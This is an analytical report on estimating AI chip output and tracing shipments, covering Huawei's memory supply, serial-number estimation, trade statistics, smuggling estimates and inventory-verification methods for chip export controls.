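Only the 240,000 chips in the third row depend on HBM that China can make itself. The HBM sources are not interchangeable, because each of the 950DT's four memory sites needs a stack of at least 24 gigabytes. The 16-gigabyte stacks in the old stockpile have too little capacity, so Epoch AI assigns them to the 910C.

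Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026 by subtracting the memory that went into earlier chips. It calculates in gigabytes, but the same steps apply when counting memory stacks.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks stockpiled by the end of 2024 | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80 percent | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 7.6 million |
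| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |
| 910Cs at eight stacks each and 80 percent packaging yield | 280,000 |

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, because it assumes that production in 2025 used some smuggled memory in place of stockpiled memory. This gives the 430,000 chips in the forecast.

The remainder is uncertain because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. If Huawei had received 90 percent of the stacks rather than 80 percent, the remainder would have been enough for another 410,000 910Cs instead of another 280,000. The starting date matters even more, and Epoch AI subtracts only the chips made in late 2024 and in 2025. If the same stacks had to cover all of SemiAnalysis' estimated output for 2024 and 2025, Huawei would have had enough left for only about 36,000 chips. This would fit SemiAnalysis' prediction that the foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025.

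The smuggling figures are weaker still, and Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative". It looks for unusual increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and converts the excess into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. The 80,000 chips in the last row of the forecast contain 7.7 million gigabytes, worth about $115 million at that price. If smugglers charged twice as much, the same revenue would account for half as many chips.

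The forecast's total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 950PRs from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than calculating it from parts. Half of the estimate is therefore Huawei's target, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the forecast.

The 950PR also shows how a company can get around a component limit. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. They knew Huawei could use slower memory but considered it unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI's forecast contains 750,000 chips with HBM, which is consistent with their prediction, and another 750,000 without it.

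Logic dies are unlikely to limit production in 2026. The 1.07 million 950s in the forecast need about 2.7 million good dies, allowing for packaging losses. At the yields calculated above, each wafer provides 62 to 86 good dies, so Huawei needs roughly 31,000 to 43,000 wafers for the year. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Even if edge losses and lower yields doubled the requirement, two months of that capacity would be enough.

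#### Turning memory wafers into chips

Estimates of new Chinese HBM depend heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate in December. At that rate all year, CXMT would use 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, so most of the year's growth comes too late to affect the chips finished in 2026. Together, these assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output from domestic HBM by three quarters.

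Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 packages, or 200,000 finished chips after packaging losses. The upper end of their range would require 2.4 million stacks even if every package worked. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is similar, but it is for the 950DT, which uses four stacks per chip instead of eight.

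A higher forecast comes from Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*. They expect Chinese manufacturers to make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70 percent. The arithmetic works only if the 7 million are stacks:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.70 = 612,500 chips

A stack usually contains at least eight memory dies. If the 7 million were individual dies, they would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working chips. Making 600,000 chips would take about 55 million dies. Grunewald and Akula also describe Samsung's 7 million stockpiled stacks as "HBM chips", so they probably use both words for a finished stack.

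With the correction, their forecast of 7 million stacks is three and a half times the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected. Seven million dies would have made fewer than 1 million stacks. Grunewald and Akula call their estimates highly uncertain.

### Counting from serial numbers

During the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured and destroyed tanks. If a factory numbers its products in order from 1, a small sample can reveal how many it has made. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the standard estimate, which can be written as:

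N = m + m/k − 1

N is the estimated total, m is the highest serial number in the sample, and k is the number of items observed.

The highest observed number is almost always below the total, because the sample probably doesn't include the last item made. The formula corrects for this by adding the average gap between the observed numbers. In a sample of k numbers with highest number m, the m − k unobserved numbers below m are spread over k gaps, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. In a random sample, the gap above the highest number should on average be the same size.

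Statistical Consultants Ltd, a New Zealand firm, gives an example with ten serial numbers, the highest of which is 232:

N = 232 + 232/10 − 1 = 254.2

The true total was 255. The estimate came this close partly by luck, since the typical error for ten numbers drawn from 255 is about 23. The error shrinks quickly as the sample grows. For a large total, it is roughly the total divided by the sample size (N/k), so 100 random serial numbers from a million chips would usually give an answer within a few percent.

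*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) is an early account of the wartime work. Conventional intelligence, based on counting tanks on the battlefield and secretly observing factories, had put German production at about 1,400 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942. According to Statistical Consultants Ltd, the estimate from serial numbers was 246 a month, and German records examined after the war showed 245. Mental Floss' *How the Allies Used Germany's Serial Numbers Against Them* gives 255 and 256 instead. In both versions, the statistical estimate was off by one tank a month, while the conventional estimate was more than five times the recorded figure. Over those 28 months, the conventional estimate would have overstated production by about 32,000 tanks.

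#### What chips would need

The method would work on AI chips only if the manufacturer numbered them in order and investigators knew where the numbering started. If several factories number their chips separately, the estimate can be far too low or far too high. Suppose two packaging plants each number 500 chips from 1, and the highest number among 20 observed chips is 480. The formula gives 503, about half the true total. If the second plant starts at 10,001 instead, the highest number might be 10,470, and the formula would give 10,992 for the same 1,000 chips. Investigators would have to identify each plant's series and estimate it separately.

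They would also need to know whether each serial number identifies a die, a package or a server. An estimate based on die numbers would include dies that later failed in packaging or were still in a die bank. An estimate based on package numbers would include rejects if the plant numbers packages before their final test. Server numbers would give an estimate of servers, and converting it to chips requires knowing how many chips each model contains.

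The observed chips have to be close to a random sample of everything produced, which is hard when a buyer receives a whole batch. Suppose a company has made 100,000 chips, and an investigator reads 50 serial numbers in a data centre that bought chips 20,001 to 24,000. If the highest number is 23,950, the formula gives 24,428, less than a quarter of the true total. Reading every serial number in the building would not help, because the chips with higher numbers are elsewhere. Tanks captured on several fronts were probably a better sample than chips from one customer.

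Serial numbers give cumulative output, so estimating a year's production also requires manufacturing dates. If the serial numbers of chips made by the end of 2025 imply a total of 800,000, and those of chips made by the end of 2026 imply 2.3 million, output in 2026 was about 1.5 million. Without the dates, an investigator might mistake old stock for new production.

The labels must also be genuine, and smugglers have reportedly copied serial numbers from one set of servers to another. A manufacturer can hide its output even more easily by assigning serial numbers at random and keeping the list private. Germany presumably didn't expect its serial numbers to reveal its production, but a chipmaker today could read about the method before choosing how to number its products.

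## Following chips and servers through shipment data

Estimates based on revenue or components show roughly how many chips a company makes, but not where the chips go. Researchers trace them using customs statistics, freight documents, server makers' monthly sales and market research firms' counts. These sources record the same GPU at different points in the supply chain, often under different names and at different prices.

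### One GPU on its way to Texas

Suppose a factory in Taiwan packages a GPU and a contractor there mounts it on a board. A plant in Ciudad Juárez, on Mexico's border with Texas, builds the board into a server, and a truck takes the server to a Texan data centre.

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives hypothetical prices for such a chain. Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 to make the chip and sells it to a server maker for $40,000. The data centre pays the server maker $50,000 for the chip and its share of the finished server. The table uses these prices and assumes, for simplicity, that the server maker adds all $10,000 of its value in Mexico.

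| Source | What it records for this GPU |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's customs statistics | A $40,000 computer part exported to Mexico |
| Mexico's customs statistics | A $40,000 part imported, then $50,000 of server exported |
| US customs statistics | $50,000 of server imported |
| Nvidia's accounts | $40,000 of revenue |
| The server maker's accounts | $50,000 of revenue |
| A market researcher's count | A fraction of one server |

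Taiwan's national accounts track who owns goods, unlike its customs statistics, which track where goods physically move. Nvidia owns the chip when TSMC finishes it, so the accounts record a $10,000 export to the United States, even though the chip went to Mexico.

Adding up recorded exports counts a GPU's value again each time it crosses a border, so two routes to the same data centre can give different totals for one GPU.

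| Route | Recorded exports | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Server built in Taiwan | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Board from Taiwan, server built in Mexico | $40,000 + $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Board from Taiwan through the United States, server built in Mexico | $40,000 + $40,000 + $50,000 | $130,000 |

Epoch AI says that many GPUs enter the United States from Asia, go to countries such as Mexico for assembly into servers, and then return. American exports of computers and related equipment rose from around $50 billion a year in 2023 to more than $150 billion a year in 2026, and most of the growth came from re-exports of foreign-made goods.

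Subtracting American exports from American imports removes this double counting. In the example, this gives $50,000 for every route. But the subtraction has to cover several tariff codes at once, because the board leaves as a computer part and returns as a computer.

The chip trade as a whole has the same problem. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, cites United Nations data showing about $800 billion in chip exports in 2023. That is more than the $627 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2024. Miller attributes some of the excess to shipments between Hong Kong and mainland China, which the UN treats as separate customs territories.

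### When value rises without more chips

The value of a shipment, like a chip company's revenue, can grow because each GPU comes with more equipment or memory. According to Epoch AI, HSBC estimated that Nvidia's two-GPU GB200 superchips cost $60,000 to $70,000 each. It put a GB300 rack at $3 million, compared with $2.6 million for a GB200 rack.

At those prices, 72,000 GPUs are worth $2.2 to $2.5 billion as superchips, $2.6 billion in GB200 racks and $3 billion in GB300 racks. An importer that switched from superchips to GB300 racks would increase the recorded value of its shipments by 19 to 39 percent for the same number of GPUs. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into the difference between HSBC's two rack prices, because the bank may have used different methods for them.

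Memory alone can noticeably change a chip's price. Epoch AI estimates that the additional memory in an H200 adds about $4,000, or 16 percent of the price of a $25,000 H100. The price also depends on the buyer. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for each GB300 rack, at least 23 percent more than HSBC's estimate.

### Integration levels

The server industry uses numbered integration levels to describe how complete a product is. Companies differ somewhat in what they include at each level, but the usual meanings are these:

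| Level | Product | Usual US customs treatment |
|---|---|---|
| L6 | Chassis with a main board, power supply and fans, but no processors or memory | Computer part |
| L10 | Complete, tested server | Processing unit |
| L11 | Servers installed, cabled and tested in a rack | Processing unit |

A server normally enters customs statistics as a computer at L10, when it has a CPU. Revenue figures also include sales of less complete units, such as those at L6. If one company builds 1,800 chassis, another completes them as servers and a third installs the servers in 100 racks, all three record revenue from the same hardware. Counting only L10 products gives the correct total of 1,800 servers.

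For an NVL72, the compute trays are roughly L10 products and the finished rack is an L11 product, so counting at L10 gives 18 times as many units as counting at L11. L10 is usually the better level for counting servers.

### What trade statistics can resolve

National trade statistics cover all declared imports and exports, and most large economies publish them monthly. They work well for tracking the value of trade in broad product groups between countries, but they rarely identify the chip model, the final user or the number of GPUs in a server.

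The United States has a separate tariff code for GPUs, but imports under it are far smaller than TSMC's production of Nvidia chips would suggest. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) think this is probably because most GPUs arrive on boards or in servers. Miller estimates that American net imports of all semiconductors include about $50 billion a year inside other goods, more than the $40 billion recorded as chips.

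De Soyres and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve therefore combine the codes for processing units, other computer units and computer parts. World trade under the three codes was more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65 percent more than a year earlier. The total still includes ordinary computer equipment and counts some hardware more than once.

Wider definitions give very different totals. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to identify the detailed US tariff codes that cover goods for building or running AI infrastructure. Goods under those codes made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group that favours domestic manufacturing, counts nine categories of data-centre equipment worth $653 billion, or 18.6 percent of imports.

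Servers and GPU clusters account for $253 billion of the Coalition's total, which is about 7 percent of US imports. The broader figures may be useful for estimating the economic effect of data-centre construction, but the $253 billion is closer to a measure of computing hardware. Dividing it by the price of a GPU still wouldn't give the number of GPUs imported, because it also includes servers without GPUs.

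### Freight records, server makers' sales and market counts

A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo. It usually names the sender and recipient, describes the goods, and lists their weight and the number of packages. The names can link a shipment to a particular company, which national statistics can't do.

In the United States, researchers can obtain these records for cargo that arrives by sea, but not for most goods that come by air or truck, so the server from Ciudad Juárez would be missing. The named recipient may be a freight company, and the descriptions are often vague. A full AI rack can weigh more than two tonnes, so 20 tonnes of "computer equipment" could be up to ten racks with 720 GPUs in total, or a load of office computers.

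Company-level import figures are most useful when investigators can compare them with installed hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

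Taiwanese server makers' revenue figures come out much sooner than most unit estimates, because companies listed in Taiwan must publish their sales within about ten days of the end of each month. But the monthly total may combine AI servers with phones and ordinary computers, and it includes goods made at foreign plants. The totals can therefore be used to track changes in business at Foxconn or Quanta, but not to measure how much equipment left Taiwan.

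Purchasing arrangements can also distort revenue as a measure of server shipments. If the server maker in the example buys the GPU itself, it records revenue of $50,000. If its customer buys the GPU from Nvidia and supplies it for assembly, the server maker may record only its own $10,000. Switching all orders from the first arrangement to the second would cut revenue by 80 percent with no change in the number of servers.

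Adding companies' revenues together can also count the same servers twice. Wiwynn, which builds data-centre servers in Ciudad Juárez, is a subsidiary of Wistron, as the Dallas Fed notes, and Wistron's consolidated revenue already includes Wiwynn's.

Market research firms publish estimates of server shipments in units, which changing prices don't distort. They typically combine company disclosures with information from suppliers and buyers, and outsiders can rarely check the details. An "AI server" may hold four, eight or more GPUs, so 10,000 servers could contain 40,000 GPUs or 80,000. These counts are most useful when the firm publishes the integration level and the mix of models.

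### American server imports from Mexico and Taiwan

Mexico was the largest foreign supplier of computers to the United States in 2025. Opportimes (2026) gives the following import figures from the US Commerce Department:

| Supplier | US computer imports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mexico | $89.9 billion |
| Taiwan | $85.5 billion |
| Vietnam | $33.8 billion |
| Thailand | $20.8 billion |
| China | $10.8 billion |

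The ranking shows the last country the machines came from, but most of the value in Mexican servers came from other countries. The bank UBS estimates that more than 95 percent of the inputs to Mexico's computer and electronics products are imported, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026).

Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). It also imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan. If all the Taiwanese servers went into Mexican exports, trade statistics had already counted about a third of the export value as servers. Much of the rest arrived as chips and other parts. If Mexico added 5 percent of the export value, it contributed only about $4 billion.

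*Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026) puts Mexican content at 3 to 7 percent. A state official told the Financial Times that Mexico could realistically aspire to this range under current conditions, so the present share may be lower.

Published trade figures are easy to misread. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) reports $46.9 billion of Mexican server exports to the United States in the first five months of 2026, while *Implications* gives the same amount for seven months. Five months is almost certainly correct, because the Mexican bank Banamex put the total for the first half of the year at $60.4 billion, and the seven-month total can't be lower than the six-month total.

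Banamex's comparison of Mexico with Taiwan also uses figures that aren't comparable. Banamex puts Mexico's share of American server imports at 34.5 percent and Taiwan's at 36 percent, but Mexico's exports at $60.4 billion and Taiwan's at $72.2 billion. If $60.4 billion was 34.5 percent of those imports, Taiwan's 36 percent should have been about $63 billion. The Taiwanese export figure probably covers more products or comes from Taiwan's own records.

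American import data by destination state don't reliably show where the servers end up either. According to Grupo Financiero BASE, Texas received 67 percent of US computer imports from Mexico in 2025. Some of these computers went to data centres in Texas, but others may have passed through warehouses near the border on their way to customers in other states.

### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

Tracing chips through South-East Asia is harder. The blogger kakashiii111, in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, puts GPU shipments to the region at more than $8 billion and notes that this is close to Nvidia's revenue from Singapore. This is weak evidence because the blogger is anonymous, the two totals may describe different chips, and Nvidia's Singapore revenue doesn't measure deliveries there.

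That revenue grew from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The figures were based on customers' billing addresses. Many international companies buy through an office in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere.

In fiscal 2025, Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but less than 2 percent by delivery. NBC Miami (2025) gives the delivery share as about $473 million, but that is 2 percent of the Singapore billings. Two percent of Nvidia's total revenue would have been about $2.6 billion. Fortune reported that a Singaporean minister put the shares for August to October 2024 at 22 percent by billing and less than 1 percent by delivery.

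Commentators often treated the billings as shipments. In 2023, Data Center Dynamics calculated that Singapore had spent $600 per person on Nvidia chips in one quarter, compared with $60 in the United States.

In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. On this basis, the United States accounted for $149.6 billion in fiscal 2026, or about 69 percent of the company's revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Singapore disappeared from the breakdown, but that doesn't mean deliveries there had stopped.

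Suppose an American cloud company orders GPUs through its Singapore office and has them delivered to a server factory in Taiwan, which sends the finished servers to Malaysia. The old method assigned the revenue to Singapore, and the new one assigns it to the United States. A record of Nvidia's deliveries would show Taiwan. None of the three would show that the GPUs are in Malaysia.

### Comparing both sides of a border

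Mirror comparison checks one country's recorded exports to a partner against the partner's recorded imports from it. The two figures should in principle match because they cover the same shipments, but they often differ for innocent reasons.

| Reason | How it creates a gap |
|---|---|
| Timing | A server leaves Taiwan in June and arrives in July |
| Valuation | The importing country includes freight and insurance, while the exporter leaves them out |
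| Route | The exporter records the next stop, while the importer records the country of origin |
| Classification | One country records a board as a part and the other records it as a computer unit |
| Revision | Only one country has corrected its earlier figures |

For example, the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade in July 2025 under the three codes that de Soyres and colleagues use. The US put most of it under processing units. Taiwan recorded more under the codes for other units and parts. A researcher who compared only processing units would have found far more American imports than Taiwanese exports, although the totals across the three codes matched.

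Mexico recorded $78.3 billion of computer exports to the US in 2025, while the corresponding US figure for imports from Mexico was $89.9 billion, 15 percent more. The US figure may cover additional products, so the difference doesn't establish that Mexico failed to record $11.6 billion of computer exports.

Country of origin can widen or reverse such a gap. US customs treated Pegatron's Mexican-built racks as Taiwanese for some tariffs. If import statistics did the same, Mexico would record an export to the US, while the US would record an import from Taiwan. The age of the data also matters, because in June 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis revised their figures for trade in goods back to 2021 (*U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services Annual Revision*, 2026).

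A gap is more suspicious if it persists after these corrections and is concentrated in one product or route. The importer may have understated the value to pay less duty, or the exporter may have declared a false destination. Exports recorded in Taiwan as going to Malaysia that never appear in Malaysia's import data could have gone elsewhere.

Matching export and import records don't rule out smuggling. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), smugglers have relabelled shipments of AI chips as tea or toys. If they give the same false description on both sides of the border, comparing the trade recorded under the customs codes for computers will show no gap.

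### Estimates of chips diverted to China

Customs records show little about smuggling, so the main estimates rely on court cases, journalists' investigations and Chinese sellers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, predicted in 2023 that buyers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled AI chips a year. Its 2025 report estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

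CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy large quantities and send some of them to China.

The researchers also found 132 Chinese online listings for export-controlled chips. The stated quantities implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is similar in scale to the model's result, but CNAS considers the listings patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers might advertise the same chips, for instance, or claim stock they don't have.

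Epoch AI makes two estimates of chip smuggling through the end of 2025. For one, it starts with alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100e, reduces that total because some allegations may be false or overstated, and then adds an estimate of undetected smuggling. The median result is 530,000 H100e.

The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the largest source of uncertainty in this calculation. If they know of 100,000 smuggled chips and detect 25 percent of the trade, the true total is 400,000. At 10 percent it is 1 million, and at 80 percent it is 125,000. Epoch AI considers this whole range plausible. The starting figure also depends heavily on two cases, Megaspeed and servers from the American company Super Micro, which account for almost 90 percent of the alleged H100e.

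Epoch AI's other estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the quantity each might sell and adds chips that bypass them. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Its median estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

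Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk for the same two years:

| Estimate | Chips through 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI used some of CNAS's assumptions about Chinese vendors. An error in CNAS's work could therefore affect all three.

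### What shipment data miss

Goods that a company makes and delivers within one country don't appear in trade statistics. Huawei can supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips to Chinese data centres without exporting any. When servers are assembled in the country where they are used, part of an international supply chain is also missing from these statistics. Wiwynn announced a $150 million manufacturing and testing plant near El Paso, Texas, in 2025. If it builds servers there for American customers, customs statistics will show the imported parts but not the finished servers.

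Re-exports can make a country's stock of GPUs look larger than it is. If Malaysia imports 100,000 GPUs and 30,000 leave in servers that officials record only as computers, subtracting recorded GPU exports from imports would still give a stock of 100,000. Correcting this requires knowing how many GPUs each exported server contains. Undeclared exports would still be missed because they don't appear in the trade data.

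When computing power is rented, a chip can be in one country and benefit another. A Chinese company can rent 10,000 GPUs in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing any hardware. US export controls generally permit such rentals, with restrictions on particular users and uses. Epoch AI excludes them from its smuggling estimate. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate dataset of the computing capacity that leading AI developers use, whether or not they own the chips.

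Broad tariff codes group AI chips and servers with other goods, so trade data can't isolate them even when every declaration is honest. Tom's Hardware cites Taiwanese figures showing that exports to the United States rose from $111.3 billion in 2024 to $198.2 billion in 2025. The largest category was chapter 84, which includes AI servers, personal computers and nuclear reactors. The increase is consistent with a boom in AI servers, but the category is too broad to confirm one.

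## Checking reported numbers against the hardware

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a South-East Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used Company-1 to send servers with export-controlled Nvidia chips to customers in China without a licence.

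Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers in its own region. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas there for inspectors to see after the real servers had gone to China. Some were allegedly on display for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases that December, one defendant and a broker allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto replicas and their boxes.

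Most of this remains unproven. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and another defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that the company had received a grand jury subpoena (Fortune, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

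The U.S. Department of Justice gives $2.5 billion as the value of everything Company-1 bought, though press reports often use that figure for the diverted hardware alone. The department accuses the defendants of conspiring to divert "billions of dollars' worth" of servers, but the only specific amount it says reached China is at least $510 million, in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At $270,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 GPUs and $510 million about 15,000. Both GPU counts are probably too high, because the indictment also covers B200s, which cost more.

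If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted boxes and compared their labels with the sales records could have found nothing missing, because a label can be removed from the server it identifies. A reliable check has to compare the records with the physical stock and verify that the stock is real.

### Balancing the records against the stock

Nuclear inspectors use a material balance to check whether a plant still has all the uranium or plutonium it should have. The calculation covers one defined area, over a period that begins and ends with a physical stocktake:

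material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The receipts and shipments come from records, and the closing stock comes from the new stocktake. A positive result means less material is present than the records imply.

The same calculation works for a company that owns AI chips. In this hypothetical year, the company buys, sells and repairs some of them.

| Item | Chips |
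|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| New chips received | +2,000 |
| Replacements received for failed chips | +150 |
| Chips sold | −500 |
| Failed chips returned to the manufacturer | −200 |
| Failed chips destroyed under supervision | −50 |
| Closing stock according to the records | 11,400 |
| Closing stock found | 11,340 |
| Unaccounted for | 60 |

The 11,340 chips consist of 11,200 in working servers, 100 spares in a storeroom and 40 failed units waiting to go back to the manufacturer. An inspector who counted only the chips in working servers would find 200 missing instead of 60.

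Chips are easier to balance than nuclear material in bulk. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in liquid, and some of it sticks to pipes and tanks, so operators have to estimate the quantity from samples and volumes. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the balance could be wrong by 80 kilograms without any theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips come in whole units, like the sealed fuel assemblies in a reactor, so a perfect balance is possible and the owner should be able to explain every one of the 60.

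Repairs are probably the most common innocent explanation. In a GB200 system, two GPUs share a module, so a technician who returns the module because one GPU has failed also sends back a working one. If that happened with 60 of the 200 failed chips and nobody recorded the second GPU, that would explain the whole gap.

Repairs can also break the link between a chip and its serial number. A manufacturer might return a repaired unit under a new number, or send a different unit from its own stock. The totals would still balance, but the old number would be missing and the new one would have no history. Inspectors need a record that pairs each replacement with the unit it replaced, and the manufacturer has to keep its own balance for the chips in its repair centre. Spare parts need similar records, because a spare GPU board on a shelf holds as many chips as an installed one.

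A single owner's balance is weak evidence if the owner wrote all the records. Comparing it with other owners' balances strengthens the evidence, because every chip that one company reports shipping should appear in another company's receipts. The investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed compared the company's GPU imports with the GPUs at its sites, which was essentially an incomplete balance of this kind.

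Even accurate sales records won't reveal missing servers if the stocktake includes replicas. Suppose a company with no opening stock receives 5,000 servers, secretly sends them abroad and displays 5,000 replicas. It reports no shipments, so its receipts match its closing stock and no servers appear to be missing. Comparing the two figures can reveal the diversion only if somebody checks that the counted objects are real servers.

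### How many units to test

Inspectors don't have to test every chip. If a share f of the units is false and the inspectors test n units at random, the probability of finding at least one false unit is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of units are false, each tested unit has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. The chance that all 59 tested units are genuine is 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent, so 59 tests have just over a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false unit. With 58 tests, the chance is just under 95 percent.

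| Share of false units | Tests needed for 95 percent | False units in a stock of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

The number of tests needed depends on the share of false units and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 5 percent of the units are false, 59 tests give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them, whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million. A very small stock needs fewer tests, such as 45 for a stock of 100. In a stock of a million, though, 5 percent is 50,000 chips, which could train a powerful model. Finding a small hidden cluster in a large stock takes far more tests. If an owner has replaced 17 of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to test about 16,000 to have the same chance of picking a replacement.

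Fifty-nine clean results also don't mean that every chip is genuine. If 2 percent were false, 59 tests would miss all of them about 30 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that the inspectors choose the units. If the owner chooses which servers to open, or knows the choice well in advance, the calculated probability no longer applies. The formula also assumes that the test detects every false unit it is used on. If it detects only half of them, the inspectors need to test 119 units instead of 59. A label check can't detect a replica with a genuine label, so no number of label checks would be enough.

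### Proving that a chip computes

A useful test makes the chip do something that a replica or a weaker chip can't do. An inspector can give it a new calculation, so that nobody has prepared the answer, and time it. At full rated speed, a task of 60,000 trillion 16-bit operations would take an H100 about 61 seconds and an H20, which is rated at about 148 trillion operations per second, about 405 seconds. Real programs run below the rated speed, so the inspector would first time the task on a chip known to be genuine.

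A speed test alone can't distinguish an H100 from an H200, because they have the same rated speed. The inspector would also have to fill the memory and read it back, since an H200 has 141 gigabytes and an H100 normally has 80. The inspector needs to disconnect the machine from outside networks, or a chip elsewhere could do the computation. When testing several chips in one server, the inspector should run them all at once so that one fast chip can't do the others' work.

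Arranging the calculations may take days, even though running them takes minutes. A running data centre has to stop a customer's job and give outside inspectors access to its machines. Hardware in storage has no power or cooling, and a liquid-cooled NVL72 tray can't run on a warehouse floor, so inspectors would have to take the sampled trays to a compatible rack. The effort would have been worthwhile in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors allege that all the servers in a warehouse were replicas. If they were, trying to run the calculations on one server would have been enough to expose the problem.

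Failed chips need a separate procedure because they can't pass the test either. Inspectors could examine the package to confirm that it was once a real chip, then seal it or watch it being destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could claim that any number of missing chips had broken down.

### Where the record begins

A stocktake shows what one owner has, but inspectors also need to know which owners to visit and how many chips to expect. Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to provide this information, and each starts tracking the hardware at a different stage.

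| Proposal | Record begins with | Information given up | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory monitoring | The wafer | Yields, customers and product plans | Inspectors or instruments at every plant |
| Chip registry | The finished package | Who owns how many chips | A report for every sale, repair and disposal |
| Location verification | The chip or server before export | Roughly where each customer's chips are | Changes to software or hardware, or regular audits |
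| Cluster threshold | The installed cluster | The place and size of data centres | Inspections of all sites above the threshold |

#### Factory monitoring

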